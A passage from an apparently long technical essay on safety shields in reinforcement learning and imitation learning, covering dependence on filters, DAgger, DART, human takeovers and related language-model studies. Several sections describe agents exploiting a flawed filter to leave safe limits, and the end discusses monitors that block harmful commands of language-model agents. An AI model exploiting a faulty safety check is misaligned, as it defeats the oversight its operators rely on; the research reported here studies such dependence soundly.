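The policies trained behind the filter won 76.5 percent of symmetric games and 77.5 percent of the others. Adding the same filter to a finished policy usually made it safer but barely improved its play, and in the attack-and-defence game it lowered the win rate of three methods out of four. Some of these rates varied a lot between training runs, but the overall pattern is clear. The policies given the filter only after training kept proposing actions that it had to change, and the changes disrupted their tactics.

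In tests against a human, the physical robot scored in 7 of 10 attacks and prevented a score in 7 of 10 defences. The best comparison policy succeeded in 5 attacks and 6 defences, so these trials alone do not establish a difference. The simulated results are much stronger evidence. In simulation, policies trained and run with the filter still had a violation in 10 percent of symmetric games and 12 percent of the others. Wu and colleagues did not test these policies without the filter.

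*FAITH* supports the same conclusion with an ablation, which removes one part of the method at a time. On a *Circle* task like the one above, a policy trained through the filter had an average return of 19.2. When the policy trained without the filter's corrections, the return fell to 9.0 and the safety rate fell from 100 to 98.4 percent. The filter was also learning from the policy's data, so part of the drop could come from a worse filter. In a separate test, a new policy trained through the finished filter had a return of 18.5, almost as high as the original. The policy and filter therefore did not have to learn together, as long as the policy could adapt to the filter. Each result is an average of three training runs.

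A filter can make a new strategy possible. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), an agent chooses both a control action and how long to wait before the next one. Without the shield, it used 1.27 to 1.84 times as many control steps per episode, because the shield let it safely wait longer between actions. The agent's skill at saving steps therefore depends on the shield, which becomes a problem if the shield makes a mistake.

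### When the filter is wrong

A mistaken filter does more harm if the agent learns to exploit the mistake. *FAITH* gives an example in which an object moves along a line and must stay between −1 and 1. It earns the most reward at −2 and 2, so the task always draws it out of bounds. Its acceleration can't exceed 1, but the policies were trained through a simplified barrier filter that ignores this limit and assumes the agent can change its speed at will.

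One version of the filter let the object approach the boundary at up to three times the remaining gap per second. At a gap of 0.5, that allows a speed of 1.5, and stopping from that speed takes a distance of 1.5²/2, or about 1.1, which is more than the gap itself. The policy trained through this filter was safe in none of its test episodes. Another version allowed only half the gap per second, so the object always had room to stop, and the policy stayed safe in 99.95 percent of episodes. Both filters used the same wrong model, but the second filter's lower speed limit masked the error.

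Weakening *FAITH*'s own filter had a similarly abrupt effect. Training includes a weight on safety. At half the usual weight, the policy was still safe in 99.99 percent of episodes, but at a quarter it was safe in only 0.01 percent. Its return rose because the reward was higher outside the limits and included no penalty for leaving them. In these experiments, the filter was already wrong during training, and nothing else discouraged the agent from leaving the limits.

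A filter can also fail by not looking far enough ahead. Brorholt and colleagues designed a task in which the agent chooses between two roads, each 100 steps long. The safe road gives less reward. When the filter looked 75 steps ahead or fewer, agents took the dangerous road and failed in 40.1 percent of episodes, the same rate as agents with no filter. When it looked 100 steps ahead, they never failed. In the gravity-well task, extending the horizon from 6 steps to 200 cut the failure rate from 47.1 to 1.5 percent, but it also cut the average reward from 24.6 to 1.2.

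In *Detecting Is Not Choosing*, Bolla (2026) deliberately degraded a filter to see how accurate it had to be. The filter supervised simulated robot arms controlled by large pretrained models that turn images and instructions into actions. It first tested the model's plan in a copy of the simulator. If the plan was predicted to break a rule, such as by pushing a bystander object more than 5 millimetres, the filter simulated 15 alternatives and chose the one with the fewest violations. If all looked unsafe, it could lift the arm away. With exact information, the filter raised the share of safe episodes in one set of tasks from 70.5 to 94 percent.

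Bolla then added random errors to the object positions that the filter received. A median error of 3.18 millimetres removed 70 percent of the safety gain in one set of tasks and 34 percent in another. As errors grew, the filter's selection of safe plans deteriorated long before its detection of dangerous ones. In an offline test with a median error of 2.35 millimetres, it still detected dangerous plans very reliably. But when the first plan was unsafe and a safe alternative existed, it selected a safe one only 61 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent with exact positions and 28 percent by chance. A correcting shield must both detect danger and select a safe alternative, so tests that measure only detection would miss this problem.

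A neural network that estimated the positions from images, a realistic source of error, did more damage than its average accuracy suggested. In a quarter of decisions, its errors caused the filter to register that the robot had already broken a rule. The filter then stopped checking for further violations of that rule.

The models in these tests had trained without the filter, so when the filter weakened, they kept whatever caution they already had. A policy trained behind it might have been less cautious. Bolla's experiments don't settle that, but they show that errors of a few millimetres can remove most of a filter's value.

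A filter can make a policy less safe than it was alone. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) tested a filter that predicts danger with a learned model of the world. The filter raised the failure rate of a policy that had imitated 200 safe demonstrations from 44 to 51 percent, but lowered the rate of a policy trained by reinforcement learning from 41 to 30 percent. A version that also avoided situations where its model's predictions were uncertain cut the second policy's failure rate to 20 percent, but it intervened on 38 percent of steps, up from 7 percent.

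*Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) proposes adjusting the filter to the policy. Every setting of the filter is safe within the conditions that its designers have certified, so it can interfere less with a competent policy there. Outside those conditions, safety is no longer guaranteed, and the filter leaves a wider margin where the policy seems less trustworthy. The policy's own skill then matters again, but it may be hard to judge, because a policy whose bad proposals have never been allowed to fail could be confident without good reason.

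### When the filter is missing

Removing the filter after training tests the worst case, in which it stops working. Hamilton and colleagues ran such tests on simulated spacecraft that had to dock slowly enough not to crash. In each condition, they used PPO to train ten agents behind a filter that switched to a backup controller. In the two-dimensional version, agents trained without a correction penalty docked successfully in 92 percent of attempts with the filter and 34 percent without it. With a small penalty, the figures were 73 and 46 percent. In the three-dimensional version, agents trained with the penalty succeeded in 89 percent of attempts with the filter and 92 percent without it. On a pendulum task, no agent depended on the filter.

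How much this gap matters depends on how often the filter fails. If the filter were unavailable on one docking attempt in a thousand, at random, the drop from 92 to 34 percent would lower the overall success rate by less than 0.1 percentage points. An engineer might accept that in exchange for faster training. If it were unavailable on one attempt in ten, the loss would be almost 6 points.

Filters tend to fail in unusual conditions, where their models are most likely to be wrong and the policy needs the most skill.

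It is also hard to predict which agents will be helpless without the filter. Hamilton and colleagues found that even in the conditions that produced dependence, only some of the ten agents developed it, and these differed from the rest only in their random seeds. An engineer who wants to know what a particular policy could do in an emergency has to test it without its filter, preferably in a simulator.

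## Training that shows the learner mistakes and recoveries

An agent can lack experience of danger even if it has never had a shield. In imitation learning, a program learns to copy an expert's actions from recorded demonstrations. A good expert seldom gets into trouble, so the demonstrations contain few examples of recovery. *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) describes a self-driving car from 1989 that steered towards the edge of the road and could not recover. The usual remedy is error-exposing training, which deliberately shows the learner mistakes, near-failure states or recoveries.

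### How small copying errors add up

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a limit on how badly an imitator can do. Suppose a task lasts T steps and each step costs between 0 and 1, such as 1 for every step a car spends off the road. In the states the expert visits, the learner picks a different action from the expert with probability ε. Its expected total cost J(π) then satisfies

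J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

where J(π*) is the expert's cost. The square appears because one error can spoil every step after it. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, isolated errors would affect 0.1 steps on average. But if the first error takes the learner into unfamiliar states where it does everything wrong, it will spend about 5 steps in trouble on average. The formula allows for up to 10. For some tasks the cost really does grow this way, so doubling the length of the task roughly quadruples the damage.

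A better guarantee holds if the learner's error rate is ε in the states that it visits itself:

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε

Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The bound holds because, as the learner takes over from the expert one step at a time, starting with the first, each extra step adds at most u times the chance that the learner gets it wrong. If the expert can repair any error at a cost of 2, the extra cost in the example is at most 0.2.

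The improvement depends on errors being repairable. No expert can undo a jump from the cliff, so u could be as large as T in that case, and the second formula would give no better guarantee than the first.

### Letting the learner drive

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, is an algorithm by Ross and colleagues that aims for a low error rate in the learner's own states. It works in a loop:

1. The expert performs the task, and the program trains a first policy on the recorded states and actions.
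2. The policy performs the task, and the expert labels each state it reaches with the action the expert would have taken.
3. The program adds these labelled states to all the earlier ones and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3, then keeps the policy that does best in a validation test.

After a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of the policies satisfies the second formula up to a constant. Here ε is the error of the best single policy on all the collected data, so DAgger can't help much if the policy is too simple to copy the expert in the states that data covers.

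The researchers tried DAgger in *Super Tux Kart*, a racing game, on a track that floats in space. When the policy was trained only on a human expert's laps, the kart kept falling off. More laps did not help, because most of them were alike and did not show how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each.

In *Super Mario Bros.*, the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. Policies that copied it often got stuck against obstacles, a position missing from the demonstrations. DAgger's policies got stuck there too, but the expert then labelled those states, and later policies learned to get free.

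The expert can also take some of the actions in step 2. Mario travelled 3,030 on average when the expert's share of control halved each round, and 2,980 when the learner had full control from the second round. Ross and colleagues suggest that full control filled the early data with repeated examples of Mario stuck in one place, and that occasional actions by the expert freed him. Learning was much slower when the expert's share fell by only 10 percent a round.

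A DAgger expert lets the learner's action go ahead and only records the better one, whereas a correcting shield replaces the action. Letting mistakes happen is harmless in a game that puts a fallen kart back on the track, but it could wreck a physical robot. Gadipudi and colleagues avoided this danger by training the learner to imitate their filter at synthetic states.

### Making the expert recover

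DART leaves the expert in control but adds random disturbances to the expert's commands during the demonstration. The expert has to correct for them, so the demonstration includes both small deviations and recoveries. At the cliff, a disturbance might push the expert towards the edge, and the learner's training data would then include the expert's step back.

The disturbances should resemble the mistakes that the trained robot will make. DART therefore trains a provisional policy and sets the covariance of the noise, which describes its size and direction, to match that policy's errors:

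Σ = average of (robot's action − expert's action)(robot's action − expert's action)ᵀ

If the robot's steering is typically off by 0.2 and its braking by 0.05, DART disturbs the steering four times as strongly. It then scales the noise to match the total error the researchers expect from the finished robot.

Laskey and colleagues proved that noise lowers an upper bound on the mismatch between the recorded states and those the robot will visit. But without noise, the bound is infinite if the robot ever deviates from the expert, so even badly chosen noise would lower it. The experiments are more informative. On four simulated walking and running tasks, DART performed as well as DAgger, while noise of equal size in every direction led to unsafe policies. During training on the hardest task, a simulated humanoid, DART's noise reduced the expert's reward by only 5 percent, whereas the policies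 that DAgger ran earned over 80 percent less than the expert.

They also tested it on a physical robot that had to push objects aside in a cupboard to reach a mustard bottle. Four people each gave 10 ordinary demonstrations and then 30 more under each condition. The robot succeeded in 49 percent of tests when trained on ordinary demonstrations and 79 percent when trained on demonstrations with noise. With twice the noise variance, it succeeded in 72 percent, perhaps because the disturbances had become too strong for the people to handle.

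Noise doesn't help if the robot has enough data to copy the expert perfectly. It also prepares the robot to recover only from small deviations, because the demonstrations stay close to the expert's usual path.

### When a person takes over the robot

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, combined human correction with trial and error. A person watches a robot arm as it learns and takes control when the arm gets stuck or is heading for a bad outcome. During a takeover, the person acts like a correcting shield. The program records all executed actions but stores the human ones in two collections, so training draws on the human actions more often.

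The robots learned tasks such as installing computer parts, assembling furniture and fitting a timing belt. Most tasks took between 1 and 2.5 hours of training, and the robots succeeded in all 100 trials of each task. The supervisors took over less often as training went on, and eventually not at all, so the robots had not come to rely on them.

Robots that learned without takeovers did far worse, even when they started with 200 demonstrations instead of the usual 20 to 30. They succeeded in 48 percent of trials at inserting a memory card and in none at assembling a car dashboard. Robots trained by imitation with a similar amount of human correction, but no reinforcement learning, succeeded in 29 percent of the memory card trials and 41 percent of the dashboard trials. The researchers report one success rate per task and don't show how much it varied across training runs, but differences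 this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

Here, heavy supervision early in training produced more skill, probably in part because of its timing. A shield usually acts before the agent gets into difficulty, but these supervisors often acted afterwards, so the training data included both the difficulty and the recovery. The robots also explored on their own between corrections, and Luo and colleagues found that they improved faster when the person made specific corrections and otherwise did not intervene. A separate low-level controller kept contact safe, so the supervisor did not have to prevent every mistake.

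The trained robots could also recover from new disturbances. When someone forced a gripper open during a task, the robot grasped the object again and continued. Luo and colleagues attribute this to exploration during training, though they show the recoveries through examples and do not report a success rate.

### Credit for a rescue

Luo and colleagues also warn operators against repeatedly making long takeovers that end in success, because these cause the critic to overestimate values, particularly early in training. Their own takeovers were long at first, when the robots could do little alone, and shorter later.

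Suppose a robot lets a plug slip, and a person takes over and inserts it ten steps later for a reward of 1. With a discount factor of 0.98, the state at the takeover looks worth about 0.8, although the robot would have failed from there on its own. Training can then credit most of that value to the action that let the plug slip.

In principle, the learning rule should prevent this because, like Virtual Sarsa, it takes the next action in its update from the robot's own policy. But the person overrode that action, so the critic has no data on its outcome. The critic has to extrapolate, and a successful human action in the same state may raise its estimate for the robot's action.

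Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, developed a method called PACT to take back this undeserved credit. A small network, trained on demonstrations, estimates how much of the task is complete. If its estimate drops before a takeover, PACT treats the steps from that point as faulty. It then compares the critic's values for the two actions at the takeover:

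gap = max( Q(s, robot's action) − Q(s, human's action), 0 )

A positive gap means the critic scores the robot's rejected action higher than the human's action. PACT subtracts the gap from the learning targets for the faulty steps, with full weight on the last step and less on earlier ones. If the critic gives the robot's action 0.9 and the human's 0.7, the last target falls by 0.2. PACT also trains the policy directly to move towards the human's action and away from its own.

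On five tasks with a physical arm, PACT raised the average success rate from the earlier method's 58.0 percent to 82.5 percent. The share of training steps under human control fell from 47.1 to 32.3 percent. PACT changes both the critic and the policy, and these figures measure the combined effect. On the hardest task, the earlier method succeeded only 10 percent of the time after more than two hours of training.

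PACT corrects the order of the two values but not necessarily their level. If the critic gives the robot's action 0.7 and the human's 0.8 when the first should be near 0, the order is already right, so the gap is zero and the inflated value remains. The correction penalty at the cliff had a similar weakness. *ReF-HIL* (2026) raises the related problem that a critic can rank human actions correctly and still undervalue them.

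The corrections may also be poor. *ROVE* (2026) treats human takeovers of humanoid robots as a mixture of good and bad examples, because these robots are hard to control remotely. It cites evidence that a mismatch at the moment of takeover can make the robot's hands jump and worsen its performance afterwards.

Other methods try to get more from each human correction. *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025) describes IntervenGen, which uses a few human takeovers to generate many more recoveries around the same failure states. *UniIntervene* (2026) leaves most rescues to a model that steps in when the estimated value of the robot's situation stagnates or falls. The method reduced human takeovers by 57 percent and improved average success by 8.6 percent. But if earlier rescues have inflated the value estimates, the model might step in too late.

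### Failing inside a learned model

The methods above put a real or simulated robot in difficulty. Shperberg and colleagues limit the harm by allowing each catastrophic action only once. Their program stores the state and action in a table, and a shield blocks that combination for every agent that shares the table. In a small test environment, their agents made fewer catastrophic mistakes than ordinary PPO agents and earned more reward. The method assumes that the agent finds out which action caused the catastrophe, and it doesn't suit robots whose exact state never recurs. A single bad outcome may also change the policy very little, so an agent without the table might repeat the mistake.

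A learner can also fail in a model of the world while a shield protects the real system. Goodall and Belardinelli do this in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*. They start with a simple backup controller and a region in which it can keep the system safe indefinitely. Like the rollout-based filter for the simulated car, the shield predicts what would happen if the learner took its proposed action and the backup then took over. It allows the action only if the system would very probably stay safe and return to the region within a fixed number of steps.

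The predictions come from Gaussian processes, statistical models that estimate both the next state and the uncertainty of that estimate. The program fits these models to data from the shielded system, then trains the policy only on their predictions. It picks a recorded state, runs a short simulation of the policy from that state without the shield, and uses the result to update the policy. If the simulated run breaks a safety limit, the program ends it and the agent receives no further reward. The agent can therefore experience failures in simulation that the shield prevents in reality.

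Goodall and Belardinelli tested the method on ten simulated tasks, with five training runs each. Once the models were accurate, the shielded agents had no violations in any task. In seven tasks, counting two ties, they also had the highest return of the methods that were perfectly safe, two of which had exact information about how the environment worked. In some tasks, though, avoiding violations greatly reduced the reward. When a cart had to move at a set speed while balancing a pole, the shielded agent earned 30.7, compared with 152 for constrained policy optimisation, which was unsafe 2 percent of the time.

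The researchers also ran a removal test after every policy update in two tasks: balancing a pole and driving a car that must build up speed to climb a hill. The unshielded policy learned both tasks quickly. In pole balancing, it reached the best possible performance with less than a tenth of the experience that the two comparison methods needed. But the researchers report that the policy was still unsafe by itself at the end of training and relied on the shield to prevent violations.

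So letting the agent fail in a model did not reliably produce a policy that was safe without the shield. One reason may be that after a simulated violation, the agent loses only the rewards from the rest of a short run, so a risky action can still be worthwhile. The models may also be least accurate near failure, because the shield keeps the real system away from those states. A larger penalty for simulated violations would discourage risky actions but would not make the models more accurate.

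The method also requires engineers to supply the backup controller and its safe region in advance. Some real violations occurred early in training, before the models were accurate, and the calculations become computationally demanding for systems with more than about 20 state variables.

A backup's recoveries can also be too crude to help the learner. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding* (2024) points out that many backups simply stop the robot in front of an obstacle, which frequently holds back learning. Its shield instead plans recoveries that also make progress on the task. Goodall and Belardinelli included both kinds of shield in their comparison. On each of four obstacle-avoidance tasks, the shield with planned recoveries had a higher average return than the older kind (32.7, 20.2, 4.3 and 11.3, compared with 8.3, −1.8, −0.7 and −1.1), although returns varied widely between runs. Both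 shields stayed on, so the results don't show which one would leave the agent more capable without a shield.

### Mistakes in a language model's training text

Ross and colleagues also applied DAgger to handwriting. Their program read a word letter by letter, using its guess at the previous letter as a clue to the next. It correctly identified 83.6 percent of letters in tests when it had trained with the correct previous letter, and 85.5 percent when it had trained with its own guesses. Language models have a similar problem because they learn to continue text that people wrote, but in use they have to continue their own, including any mistakes in it.

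In *Physics of Language Models: Part 2.2* (2024), Tian Ye and colleagues trained models on synthetic school mathematics problems whose solutions included wrong steps, each followed immediately by a correction. These models solved problems more accurately than models trained on the same amount of error-free text. As in DART, the researchers inserted the errors instead of collecting the model's own.

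Later in 2024, Aviral Kumar and colleagues reported in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* that training on recorded corrections often worked poorly, partly because the recorded mistakes differed from those the model made itself. They got better results by training the model on its own attempts at correction, for reasons similar to those behind DAgger.

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained small language models on different proportions of ordinary and toxic text. More toxic text made the models more toxic at first, but it also gave them a more distinct internal representation of toxicity, which made it easier to suppress afterwards. After suppression, models that had seen toxic text had a better balance between low toxicity and general ability.

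In *Deep Ignorance*, also from 2025, removing data achieved its purpose. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered text about dangerous biology out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models remained poor at the subject even after 10,000 steps of further training on such text, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. However, the models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

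These two results are compatible because the goals differ. Li and colleagues wanted a model that could produce toxic language but would avoid it, and examples helped make the distinction clear. O'Brien and colleagues wanted a model that lacked certain knowledge, so they intended the skill to be missing.

A data filter removes other people's text before the model learns from it, whereas a correcting shield changes the results of the agent's own choices and so can also create false credit. Neither the toxicity study nor *Deep Ignorance* involved that kind of false credit, so they are weak evidence about what a shield would do to a language model.

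Whether shielding degrades the skills of language-model agents remains an open question. A direct test would train a language-model agent, such as one that runs commands on a computer, behind a monitor that blocks harmful commands, then test it with the monitor removed. None of these four language-model studies did this, and the removal tests by Könighofer, Hamilton, Yang, Gadipudi and their colleagues all used game-playing agents, simulated vehicles or robots.
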